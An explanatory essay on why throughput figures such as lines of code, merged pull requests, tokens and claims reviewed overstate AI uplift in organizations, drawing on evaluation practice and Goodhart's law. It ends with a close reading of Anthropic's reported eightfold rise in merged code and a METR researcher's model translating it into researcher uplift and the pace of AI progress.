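# Why Throughput Numbers Mislead as Evidence of AI Uplift in Organizations

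## Throughput, outcomes and uplift

Throughput is the number of items that a person, team or system completes per unit of time, such as claims reviewed per month or changes merged into a program per week, regardless of what the items are worth. In the theory of constraints, a school of management, the word covers only what a firm has sold, but organizations reporting on AI usually mean the plain count. Uplift is how much better people or organizations do with AI than they would have done without it. When an organization adopts an AI system, a rise in throughput is often the first effect it can report. That rise is sometimes a roughly accurate measure of uplift, but it can also be badly off, mostly for reasons that evaluators of public programs knew long before AI.

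In an imaginary claims office, staff review insurance or benefits claims and approve or reject each one. Without AI, they review 1,000 claims a month. With an AI system that reads the file and drafts a recommendation, they review 4,000. If both figures are accurate, throughput has risen fourfold, but we still don't know whether the office does its job better, or by how much.

### From activity to outcome

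Evaluators usually draw the path from effort to result as a chain. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's version, the program logic model, shows how an organization does its work by linking activities to outcomes and setting out the assumptions in between. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* uses a similar model, the theory of change, which runs from inputs through outputs and outcomes to long-term impacts and includes risks and unintended consequences. For AI in organizations, it helps to divide the chain a little differently, because a lot can happen between someone finishing an item and anyone using it.

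Activity is the effort that goes into the work, and output is the items the work produces. The delivered result is the part of the output that reaches people and gets used. The outcome is the change the organization wanted from the work.

| Link | Software company | Claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Tokens used (the fragments of text that an AI model reads and writes) | Hours that staff spend on files |
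| Output | Finished code changes | Reviewed claims |
| Delivered result | A new version that customers install and use | Decisions that reach claimants, with the payments that follow |
| Outcome | Fewer failures, or a job that customers could not do before | Valid claims paid promptly and in full, invalid ones refused |

The line between activity and output is a matter of taste. LeadDev's *AI-powered teams ship more code but deliver less* (2026), an article in the software trade press, counts tokens, lines of code and pull requests as activity. A pull request is a proposed change that other programmers review before it joins the main code, and it could equally be called output. Either way, it comes before the change reaches any customer.

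AI tools can increase the amount of code written far more than the number of software releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three in use, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code as the comparison group would predict. Commits, the bundles of related changes that a developer records together, rose to 2.8 times the expected number, projects per developer to 1.5 times, and releases, the packaged versions meant for use, to 1.3 times.

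So one manager could report a seventeenfold gain and another a 30% gain for the same team in the same month, and both could be telling the truth.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Android and Chrome stores, where the number of new apps rose sharply or at least stopped declining in 2025. Total use of each month's new apps over the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the stores. The economists cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or users need longer to find them, and they expect the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI tools take over later stages of the work. Their data contain no direct measure of software quality, so the last row of the table is empty even for a study of this size.

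### Proxies

Organizations count output because outcomes are slow to appear, hard to observe or open to dispute. The count is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Proxies are unavoidable. Demirer and colleagues use weekly commits as their main measure of task-level productivity. They argue that researchers have no agreed measure of a developer's productivity, while commits are natural units of coding work that the field already tracks and that arrive every week.

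They also tested whether the proxy had failed because AI merely led developers to split the same work into smaller commits. If so, the average number of lines per commit should have dropped, and it did not. This check is useful but weaker than it looks, because AI tools tend to write wordy code, which would keep the lines per commit high even if the work behind each commit had shrunk.

Lines of code are the standard example of a bad proxy. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity*, a lesson on measuring programmers' work, retells a story from Apple in the early 1980s, when the company tracked lines written per day. The programmer Bill Atkinson replaced 2,000 lines with a shorter and faster algorithm and handed in a timesheet showing minus 2,000, so the company's measure counted an improvement as a loss. A companion piece, *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026), also from Third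 Bit, applies the lesson to AI and says that a team whose lines per developer rise by 40% after adoption has measured verbosity and not productivity. This goes slightly too far, since some of the additional code may be good, but the line count doesn't show how much.

### Uplift, and the comparison it needs

An uplift figure means little without a stated measure. The claims office has a fourfold uplift in claims reviewed, but its uplift in correct decisions or money saved could be different, or even negative.

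METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people do the work they did before AI, and uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they choose now that AI is available. Employers most want to know the value uplift, which is the factor by which the value of someone's total work rises after they change which tasks they do. METR shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the value uplift is at least as large as the uplift on old tasks and at most as large as the uplift on new ones. An organization that times its staff only on tasks they now use AI for will therefore tend to overstate its gain.

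*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for people who run experiments on AI, avoids "uplift" as a main label because the term presupposes improvement. It prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. The objection is sound, but "uplift" is in common use, and it does little harm if readers remember that uplift can be negative.

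Every uplift figure depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people and work without the AI. Nobody can observe it, because the claims office cannot go through the same March both with and without the system. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's evaluation handbook, therefore calls for impact evaluations to establish what changed, by how much, and how much of the change the intervention caused.

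The counterfactual can't be observed, so the evaluator has to estimate it, and the uplift figure is only as good as that estimate. Most organizations use performance in the period before the AI arrived as the estimate. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates such before-and-after comparisons as weak, particularly with only one measurement before and one after, because other things may have changed in the meantime. The claims office, for example, might have hired people or shortened its form in the same quarter.

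Another stand-in is to ask people how they would have managed without AI. METR (2026) surveyed people this way but warned against taking their answers at face value, because participants in one of its earlier studies had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

Demirer and colleagues made a more careful comparison by matching each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They went back a year because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption were probably using AI privately.

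Even with matching, a selection effect can distort the comparison if the people, tasks or cases observed are not typical of those the claim is about. If the keenest reviewers in the claims office volunteer for the new system, their speed reflects their keenness as well as the system. The choice of tasks can cause the same problem. In a study by METR (2026), developers' expectations about AI affected which tasks they put forward.

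The best-known remedy is the randomized trial, which randomly assigns who or what gets the AI, so that the groups differ only by chance and by the AI. Such a trial is easier to run with software than with most things a government or company might test, because an administrator can switch access on and off. The UK government guidance suggests randomizing by staff member, working day or individual application.

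Chance still affects the result, and researchers report how much with a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. (Strictly, a 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.) Suppose a trial finds that AI cuts the time per claim by ten minutes, with an interval from two to eighteen. The saving is probably real, though it may be small. If the interval ran from minus four to twenty-four, the data would also fit a system that slows people down. The interval accounts only for chance, so a trial that measured the wrong thing can still have a narrow one.

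### Decision quality

Assessing a claims reviewer's work requires a measure of decision quality, which is how well choices fit the information available and the harm each kind of error would do. It has to be judged over many decisions, because a careful reviewer will sometimes reject a claim that later evidence shows to be valid, and a careless one will sometimes approve a good claim without reading it. Paying a false claim loses the office money, while refusing a valid one may leave a family unable to pay its rent. A full assessment therefore has to weigh each kind of mistake by its harm, as well as counting the share of correct decisions.

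Counting decisions is far easier than judging whether they were right. The UK government guidance uses the example of an invented grants office, much like the claims office, where an AI system flags applications that may be fraudulent and officers decide whether to reject them. The evaluators can immediately count the rejections but cannot see how many were right, so they use a proxy, the share overturned on appeal. In the example, two groups of officers each handle about 20,000 applications. Officers without the system reject 5% of them and officers with it reject 10%, or 1,000 more, and the share of rejections overturned is the same in both groups. The guidance infers that the system did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applicants.

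That conclusion does not follow, because if rejections double and the same share is overturned, the number of overturned decisions doubles too. The data also leave out applicants who gave up without appealing. Even guidance written to teach sound evaluation can make this mistake, and so can a busy manager reading a dashboard.

### What the fourfold figure leaves open

The guidelines on randomized trials offer a template for a well-formed claim, which includes the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The claims office can fill in the task and the size of the change, but not most of the other items.

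The monthly count doesn't show which claims the staff reviewed. If they now review 4,000 a month, the additional 3,000 could have come from a backlog, a new category of claim, simple cases that used to pass without review, or old files that somebody reopened. A month of simple claims takes less work than a month of contested ones, even at the same count.

The figure also doesn't measure accuracy. The reviewers may be catching things they used to miss, because the system reads every page of the file. They may also be approving its recommendations after only a glance, which alone would explain much of the speed.

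Throughput also doesn't measure what happens after the decisions. Approved claims may be waiting in a payments department that still handles 1,000 a month. Wrong rejections lead to appeals, complaints or lawsuits, which often come months later and show up in another department's records.

Last, the office needs to say where its 1,000 came from. It could be last year's average, a bad month just before the launch, or the current output of colleagues who do not have the system. "Fourfold" would mean something different in each case.

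The figure is still accurate about volume, and the dispute is over what can be inferred from it. Throughput numbers are available in the first month, cost almost nothing to collect, and are needed for any later calculation of benefit, because an error rate has to be multiplied by a volume. If the additional claims resemble the old ones, staff judge them as well as before, and claimants had been waiting for an answer, then a fourfold volume is close to a fourfold benefit. Dismissing the figure is then as large a mistake as accepting it uncritically.

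A reader judging a throughput figure can check, roughly in the order the work happens, what the organization counted, whether the additional items were worth doing, and what became of them in review and delivery. They can then compare the outcome with what would have happened without AI, and see whether results changed across the whole organization. Most of the evidence for these checks comes from software, while the cases in which a wrong decision can kill come from military targeting and medicine. Measuring the quality of decisions directly takes the most resources, but it is often the only check that settles whether the figure shows uplift.

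## Why reports of AI gains count volume and speed

In a February 2026 survey of practitioners, Luo and Guo (*AI-Era Software Developer Productivity and Performance Metrics*, 2026) found widespread use of volume measures that are easy to collect, but only moderate confidence that current metrics reflect performance when people work with AI. Respondents strongly preferred measures of time saved, task complexity and the work of checking and integrating code. Ease of collection, timing and incentives therefore explain the reliance on volume better than ignorance of other measures does.

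### Cheap, early and easy to credit to a tool

Organizations usually get counts from systems they already run. A code repository records every pull request, a claims system records when each file closes, and an AI vendor's bill lists the tokens used. But finding out whether a claim was rightly refused requires paying an expert to reread the file.

Even usage data can be hard to get. For *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) considered measuring acceptance rates, the share of AI suggestions that developers keep, at the bank BNY Mellon, but could not obtain them reliably for all engineers. They surveyed developers instead, and 2,989 responded. About 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, yet about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The two answers correlated only weakly (r = 0.34, so either one accounts for about 12% of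 the variation in the other). The satisfaction figure alone would give a manager a very different impression of the tool than the time savings would.

Counts are also available early. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, which it equated to the work of 700 full-time staff. Fifteen months later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with lower quality, and Klarna began rehiring. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, treats this as the clearest case of a bold claim that did not hold up over a longer period. Klarna had also reported early satisfaction scores equal to those of human agents, so measuring quality in the first month did not prevent the mistake.

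Software has a similar lag. Third Bit cites an analysis of 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Development sped up considerably for a while, but the code became more complex and stayed that way. A manager reporting after one month would have seen mostly the speedup.

Counts are also easy to credit to a tool. Sales and customer complaints have dozens of causes, but a usage log records which lines the AI suggested, though not what effect they had. Suppose a developer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 25 and accepts 75 from an AI. The AI's share of the code is 75%, but throughput has not changed. The share would be the same whether the developer went home early or spent the afternoon correcting the 75 lines.

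### Who gains from large numbers

For a company that sells AI by the token, token volume is close to a sales figure, so investors have good reason to ask for it. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through Alphabet's programming interface rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That figure is some evidence of demand, but it doesn't measure what the tokens did for the businesses that bought them.

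Vendors are often heavy users of their own products, which blurs the line between seller and customer. In October 2024, McKenna (2024) wrote in *Fortune* that critics were accusing the technology giants of promoting AI on earnings calls without reporting any tangible effect on productivity or savings. Alphabet said it was making progress on both. Its statement that AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google, which engineers then reviewed and accepted, drew attention. Google (2024) placed this figure directly after a claim that AI was "boosting productivity and efficiency". The figure measures adoption, and Google gave no number for the productivity claim.

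Managers who buy AI tools also have reasons to report volume and speed. They have to justify the subscription, often before any outcome could have changed. Some employers expect employees to use AI. Shopify, according to Michels and colleagues, told teams to show why AI could not do a job before asking for more staff. Where such a rule applies, high usage partly reflects compliance.

### Goodhart's law

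The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when policymakers try to use it as a means of control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, which Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes alongside the original: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

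*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a statistical regularity may be real but depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. Suppose a software team merges 20 pull requests a week, each containing one finished piece of work. For years the count is a good guide to how much the team gets done, because nobody has a reason to inflate it. Then a director sets a target of 40. Developers split each change in two, the dashboard reaches 40, and customers receive exactly what they received before.

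LeadDev's *The 8 software engineering metrics AI broke* (2026) calls the AI version "tokenmaxxing". Some organizations made token spending a target, and engineers then used tokens just to meet it. The article names no organization and gives no figures per employee, so it is evidence that the practice exists but not of how common it is. Tokens per employee is especially easy to inflate, because anyone can raise it by leaving an agent running.

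LeadDev also argues that AI inflates commits, pull requests and deployments as a side effect of normal use. The article files this under Goodhart's law, but Goodhart described measures that fail under pressure, and this inflation happens without any. A pull request used to imply a certain amount of human effort, but it no longer does when an agent can produce one in minutes, even on a team whose managers never look at the count. Checking for gaming is therefore not enough to rule out inflated counts.

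### When a job has several tasks

Rewarding volume can do harm even if every counted item is genuine. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using a model of an employer and an employee whose job has several parts.

The employee divides effort among tasks, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The employer cannot see the effort, only signals of it, x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is random error. The wage is w = αᵀx + β, a fixed amount β plus a rate in α for each signal. The employer sets the rates knowing that the employee will then pick the efforts that maximize αᵀμ(t) − C(t). Rates also make pay depend partly on luck, and a cautious employee wants extra pay for that.

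Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on the case where C depends only on total effort, so all tasks compete for the same attention. Paying a higher rate for one task then draws effort away from the others. If the employer has no usable measure of a task, no rate can draw effort back to it. The harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good objective count of output.

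Suppose a reviewer in the claims office spends 30 hours a week closing files, at four an hour, and 10 hours phoning claimants about doubtful ones. To show that its AI system is helping, the office introduces a bonus of £2 per closed file. Each hour moved from the phone to the files now earns the reviewer an extra £8 for no more effort. If all 10 hours move, the weekly count rises from 120 to 160, a gain of a third. The 40 additional files are real, unlike the split pull requests, but claimants lose out when nobody looks into their doubtful cases, and the office keeps no record of the calls that were not made.

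The paper gives older examples. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces but lower quality, or worn-out machines. Teachers paid by test scores may spend less time on material the test leaves out. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students the answers.

How far this applies to AI depends on whether the tasks compete. If reading more files makes a reviewer better at spotting false claims, paying for volume might also improve detection. An AI system that frees hours could ease the conflict too, if the reviewer is allowed to spend those hours on the phone. Under the model, the employer could also find a way to measure the neglected task, or split the work so that one person does the countable part for performance pay and another does the rest on a salary.

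### The claims companies have made

Recent claims of AI gains mix shares, volumes and usage. Some come from the companies' own announcements. Others come from press reports, such as Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), or from researchers who collected them, such as Lyu, Williams and colleagues in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026).

| Company | Date | Reported figure | Source |
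|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | AI generates more than 25% of new code | Google |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | AI writes 20–30% of code in some projects | Michels and colleagues |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | 67% more merged pull requests per engineer per day | Michels and colleagues |
| Stripe | February 2026 | Over 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code | Michels and colleagues |
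| Google | April 2026 | AI generates 75% of new code | Semafor |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Claude Code, its coding agent, wrote over 80% of merged code | Lyu and colleagues |
| Alphabet | October 2026 | Customers' traffic of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute | Rijo |

Anthropic has also reported an eightfold rise in code, and armed forces have cited the number of targets their AI systems propose.

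None of the figures in the table measures value delivered per hour of work. The shares are the hardest to interpret. Michels and colleagues point out that Google disclosed no method for its figure, and that they know of no standard way to tag AI-written lines in a repository. The rise in Google's figure from 25% to 75% could therefore reflect a tripled share of AI-written code or a broader definition of "AI-written", and probably reflects some of each. Stripe's count of merged pull requests is more concrete, but it comes without the total number of pull requests or the size of the changes.

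Google also says that agents and engineers together finished a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. This claim at least includes a comparison, but one migration may be much easier than another, and Semafor says such time claims are practically impossible to fact-check from outside.

The best-known earlier claim was about speed. In a 2022 trial that its researchers wrote up in 2023, GitHub asked 95 developers to build the same small web server in JavaScript and gave some of them access to Copilot. Those with Copilot finished about 55% faster, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. GitHub sells Copilot, so it had an incentive to publish a large number. The task was also short and artificial, and the interval is wide enough to include both modest and dramatic speedups.

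Still, the trial could have found that Copilot made developers no faster, or even slower, because it timed them on a set task against a comparison group. Other researchers repeated it in more realistic conditions and mostly found smaller gains, though one trial found a slowdown. Measuring the share of code written by AI doesn't test whether developers get more done. An audit might show that Google's 75% is really 60%, but no finding about how much work its engineers get done would contradict either figure.

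### What researchers and practitioners found

Researchers also rely on easy measures, even though they have no subscription to justify. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts. A typical study used about five. Time was the most common category, with 84 of 418 uses. Studies that set out to measure productivity mostly looked at time, output and code, while well-being appeared only in the wider set of studies that the reviewers added.

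Twenty-seven of the 45 studies examined productivity explicitly, and the reviewers classified the direction of 167 results from them. About 63% were positive, 10% negative and 23% neutral, with a few mixed. Results based on people's perceptions were positive more often (71%) than those based on objective measures (55%). Results were also positive more often when researchers only described a tendency (81%) than when they ran a statistical test (54%).

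These percentages measure how often studies found a gain, not how large it was. A 2% saving counts the same as a 50% one, and a two-hour exercise the same as a year of records. Several results can come from one paper, which is why the reviewers call their statistical comparisons exploratory. Some survey questions could also hardly have shown a loss, because a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have slowed down, and the answer doesn't distinguish the two.

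Even so, the objective results are more often positive than not, so the review does not support the view that AI coding gains are imaginary. A company looking for good news would find it in the time measures, which were almost all positive, except for the time a pull request waits for review or merging. Developers' assessments of the tools were negative in five of eight results, mostly because of inaccurate output.

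Practitioners who wanted to measure more than volume have found it hard. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations who build AI coding agents, mostly at large technology companies, and surveyed another 80. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said AI had sped up their own coding. At one interviewee's firm, AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, roughly 45 times the old rate. The interviewee could not put a monetary value on the lines or the increase, and said only that the tool was clearly doing something.

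This is one firm, and its experience doesn't show that the code was worthless. Internal code rarely has a price, and a product's revenue depends on salespeople and competitors as well as programmers. The firm would therefore have struggled to value its four million lines too, but the problem became harder to ignore at 180 million. Lacking a better measure, teams in the study used soft signs such as earlier completion, lower staff turnover, and whether employees had time to use the company pool, which the same interviewee called the "swimming-pool metric".

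### When a count is good evidence

The interviewee who could not say what the code was worth still wanted to watch the line count as a "canary in a coal mine". They thought a sudden rise deserved attention, but that the firm should not use the count to manage people's performance. In the follow-up survey, about 66% of respondents rated it effective to use code volume as a diagnostic signal rather than an objective.

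There are good reasons to count volume and speed. Managers have to decide about training, licences and reviewers' workloads long before outcomes are known, and counts are available in the first week. An outcome such as wrongly refused claims may also need a far larger sample before any difference shows. Usage counts can sometimes rule out an effect without an elaborate evaluation. If staff have barely opened the new system, it cannot have caused this quarter's improvement. Steady use by people who are free to stop suggests they get something from the tool, though perhaps only convenience.

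The figures in the table do well by this standard. Whatever the exact definitions, shares of 75% or 80% at companies of this size are strong evidence that AI has become a routine part of writing software there. That is informative for someone who doubted that developers would use the tools at all.

The defence works best when the organization already kept the count for some other purpose and nobody gains by raising it. Even then, the items must have stayed much the same, because AI can inflate a count that nobody is trying to raise. An evaluator can check this with little effort by comparing the size and difficulty of a few dozen items from before and after adoption.

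The claims office might pass on both points. It has counted closed files for years to plan its staffing, it pays no bonus for closing them, and a sample of files shows the usual mix of claims. The fourfold rise would then be decent evidence that reviewers get through four times as many ordinary files, though they may not judge them as well as before. If the office puts the figure in its next budget request, next year's count will probably be weaker evidence, because the staff will know what the number is for.

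## Checking what was counted: the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its essay *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as they used to. Like most figures that companies publish, this one measures volume, but it is unusually well documented. The essay also includes the company's doubts about the figure and the results of a staff poll. A month later Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a model of what an eightfold rise would imply about the speed of research, along with the main ways the model could be wrong.

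### What the eight counts

The numerator is lines of code merged into Anthropic's production codebase. It probably misses much of what researchers write, because scripts for a single experiment are often never merged. Such figures can change a good deal with the definition of code. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share of the company's code at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, while its share of merged lines is above 80%. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputed an earlier 90% claim partly because so much depends on what is included.

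The denominator is the number of active contributors, which according to Kwa means everyone who has written merged code in the past twelve months, even one small change. If sales staff started making occasional changes, they would pull the average down, and the eightfold figure would understate the rise among engineers. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would go up even if everyone else merged the same amount of code, though Kwa thinks this unlikely. Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa reads the figure as a mean, total code divided by contributors. A few people running many AI agents at once could raise that mean well above what the median engineer merges.

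Anthropic's essay first compares current output with 2021–2025, then later with 2024. Kwa uses 2021–2024, which is equivalent to 2024 because output per engineer was flat in those years. But output was already climbing in 2025, so including that year raises the baseline. If engineers merged 1.6 times the 2024 amount in 2025, for example, the five-year average would be 12% above the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be about nine times the 2024 level. This discrepancy is small compared with the corrections below, but an outsider cannot tell which baseline Anthropic used in its calculation.

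### Anthropic's caveat and its staff poll

Anthropic called the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also said that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes the most obvious motive for padding code.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as without any AI. The question sensibly covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, not tasks they took up because AI made them easy. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and METR had shown that developers overestimate such gains.

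In April, the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, had given a similar figure, an average of about four from a survey of technical staff. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complained that the company did not publish the survey question or how long people spent on it. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the gain was about 1.55 times, and thought well-informed employees would give an estimate closer to 1.5 than to 4. In May, METR (2026) also judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions.

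Anthropic also estimated in the system card that AI had sped up its overall progress by less than a factor of two, and Kwa quotes the company as calling the effect "well short of" a doubling. Anthropic's figures for spring 2026 were therefore eightfold, fourfold and less than twofold. They need not conflict, because the first counts lines of code, the second is an opinion about people's output, and the third concerns how fast the AI models improve. Kwa's model shows how they might fit together.

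### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Kwa wanted to estimate what the note calls serial researcher uplift. An uplift of 3 means AI helps as much as making every researcher three times faster at everything, including thinking and meetings.

The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

Y = C^b × N^(1−b)

Here Y is the research produced, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and b is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Suppose code output rises by a factor M and the rest stays the same. The new level of research is (M × C)^b × N^(1−b). Dividing it by the old level cancels C and N, which leaves the researcher uplift:

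U = M^b

With M = 8, the uplift is 2.83 if b = 0.5, 1.87 if b = 0.3, and 4.29 if b = 0.7. The exponent b shrinks the gain because additional code is worth less when nobody does more of the thinking and experimenting that goes with it. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked, and kept it fixed for simplicity while acknowledging substantial uncertainty.

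The calculation includes only AI's effect on code. If AI also raised the amount of other work by a factor of 1.3, the uplift at b = 0.5 would be 3.22.

Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular degree to which code can replace other work. Kwa therefore also tried a more general function with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is of little use without the other. When it is high, they are like butter and margarine. Researchers divide their time between the two so as to get the most research done. If AI makes them g times faster per hour of coding, then

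U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic did not publish g, but it did publish M. For each σ, Kwa could therefore work out which g would produce an eightfold rise in code, and from that the uplift. With b = 0.5, the results are:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
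| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who code faster soon have all the code they can use and spend their time on other work. To merge eight times as much code in a third of the old coding time, they must have become 23 times faster at coding, but they need only somewhat more code. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly the whole week on it, almost double the old hours, so a speedup of about four is enough to explain the count. That speedup is smaller, but it applies to more hours.

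The close agreement is also partly luck, because 8 is close to e² (about 7.39), the value of M at which Kwa shows that the effect of small changes in σ on U vanishes. At M = 4.4, a value used below, the same formulas give an uplift of 2.23 for σ = 0.5 and 1.97 for σ = 2, which is a wider but still modest spread.

At σ = 0, where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, an eightfold rise is impossible. If coding took half the week and then became instant, researchers would have twice as much time for everything else and would need only twice as much code. Kwa concludes that code and other work cannot be such strict complements, but that follows only if the new lines do the same kind of job as the old ones. If engineers merge eight lines where two would have done, we can't infer anything about σ from the count.

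### Less important code and longer code

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would have serious consequences. To allow for this, Kwa divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code goes with a threefold speedup on high-stakes code. If half of all coding time before AI went on low-stakes code, the eightfold total implies that researchers now write low-stakes code 22.6 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. The uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.49, because many of the additional lines matter less. For low-stakes shares between 30% and 90%, which Kwa considers the plausible range, the uplift is between 2.66 and 2.33.

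Wordier code is a bigger problem. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten open-source developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and Kwa found that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (a 95% confidence interval). METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the line count would have suggested a gain even though the developers had slowed down.

Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code of the old kind, and with b = 0.5 the uplift drops to about 2.1. With the allowance for high-stakes code as well, it is between 1.84 and 2.08. Applying U = M^b to both ends of the interval, and to other values of b, gives a wider picture:

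| Coding share before AI (b) | No correction | Code 1.22× longer | Code 1.83× longer | Code 2.57× longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.87 | 1.76 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.56 | 2.09 | 1.76 |
| 0.7 | 4.29 | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.21 |

Kwa concludes that the uplift is probably above 2, with a reasonable central estimate of 2.5, and that it would be below 2 only if the code were wordy or barely useful, or if researchers misjudged how to spend their time. The table suggests a simpler way to get a figure below 2, which is that coding took less than a third of the working week before AI. The uplift would then be below 2 even if every new line were as good as an old one. Lowering that share, b, from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the estimate more than the central correction for length does, and the value of 0.5 is based on what a few people found reasonable.

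The correction for length might be too large or too small, because it comes from ten developers using early-2025 models, which is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026. Kwa argues from the timing of the rise that wordiness cannot explain most of it. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Newer models do not seem much wordier than those of late 2025, so the later growth should be mostly real. The argument is decent but not conclusive because, as Kwa acknowledges, researchers who produce code very fast may stop reading it, and unread code tends to bloat.

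Code quality could matter as well as length. Many Anthropic staff, though not all, believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. If they are right, the assumption that lines are equal is fairly safe with respect to quality, but the evidence is the opinion of people who work for the company that sells Claude.

The model's estimate of the value of code also depends on how much time people spend on it. If researchers code more because working with AI is fun, or because the company expects it, the formulas count the extra code as valuable even though it may not be.

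Kwa's colleague Nate Rush accepted that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from one metric. Rush estimated that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. With b = 0.5, that gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. The main formulas are easy to verify by hand, and the disagreement is over the inputs.

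### From researchers to the pace of AI progress

A lab whose researchers work twice as fast does not necessarily improve its models twice as fast, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Greenblatt's rough estimate is that the speed of AI research grows as labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this estimate, if AI makes labor 2.83 times as fast but does not change the computing power available for experiments, research goes 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, times as fast.

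There is one more step, because a lab can also improve its models by spending more computing power on training them. Greenblatt credits better algorithms with about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the rest. Only the two-thirds speeds up, so overall progress becomes 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5 times, as fast. The eightfold figure then shrinks like this:

| Quantity | Raw count | Corrected for longer code (÷ 1.83) |
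|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 | 4.4 |
| Researcher uplift (b = 0.5) | 2.83 | 2.09 |
| Speed of AI research | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| Speed of AI progress overall | 1.51 | 1.33 |

Greenblatt also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the last figure in the raw-count column to 1.24 and 1.71, respectively. With any of these figures, an eightfold rise in code is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that overall progress had not doubled.

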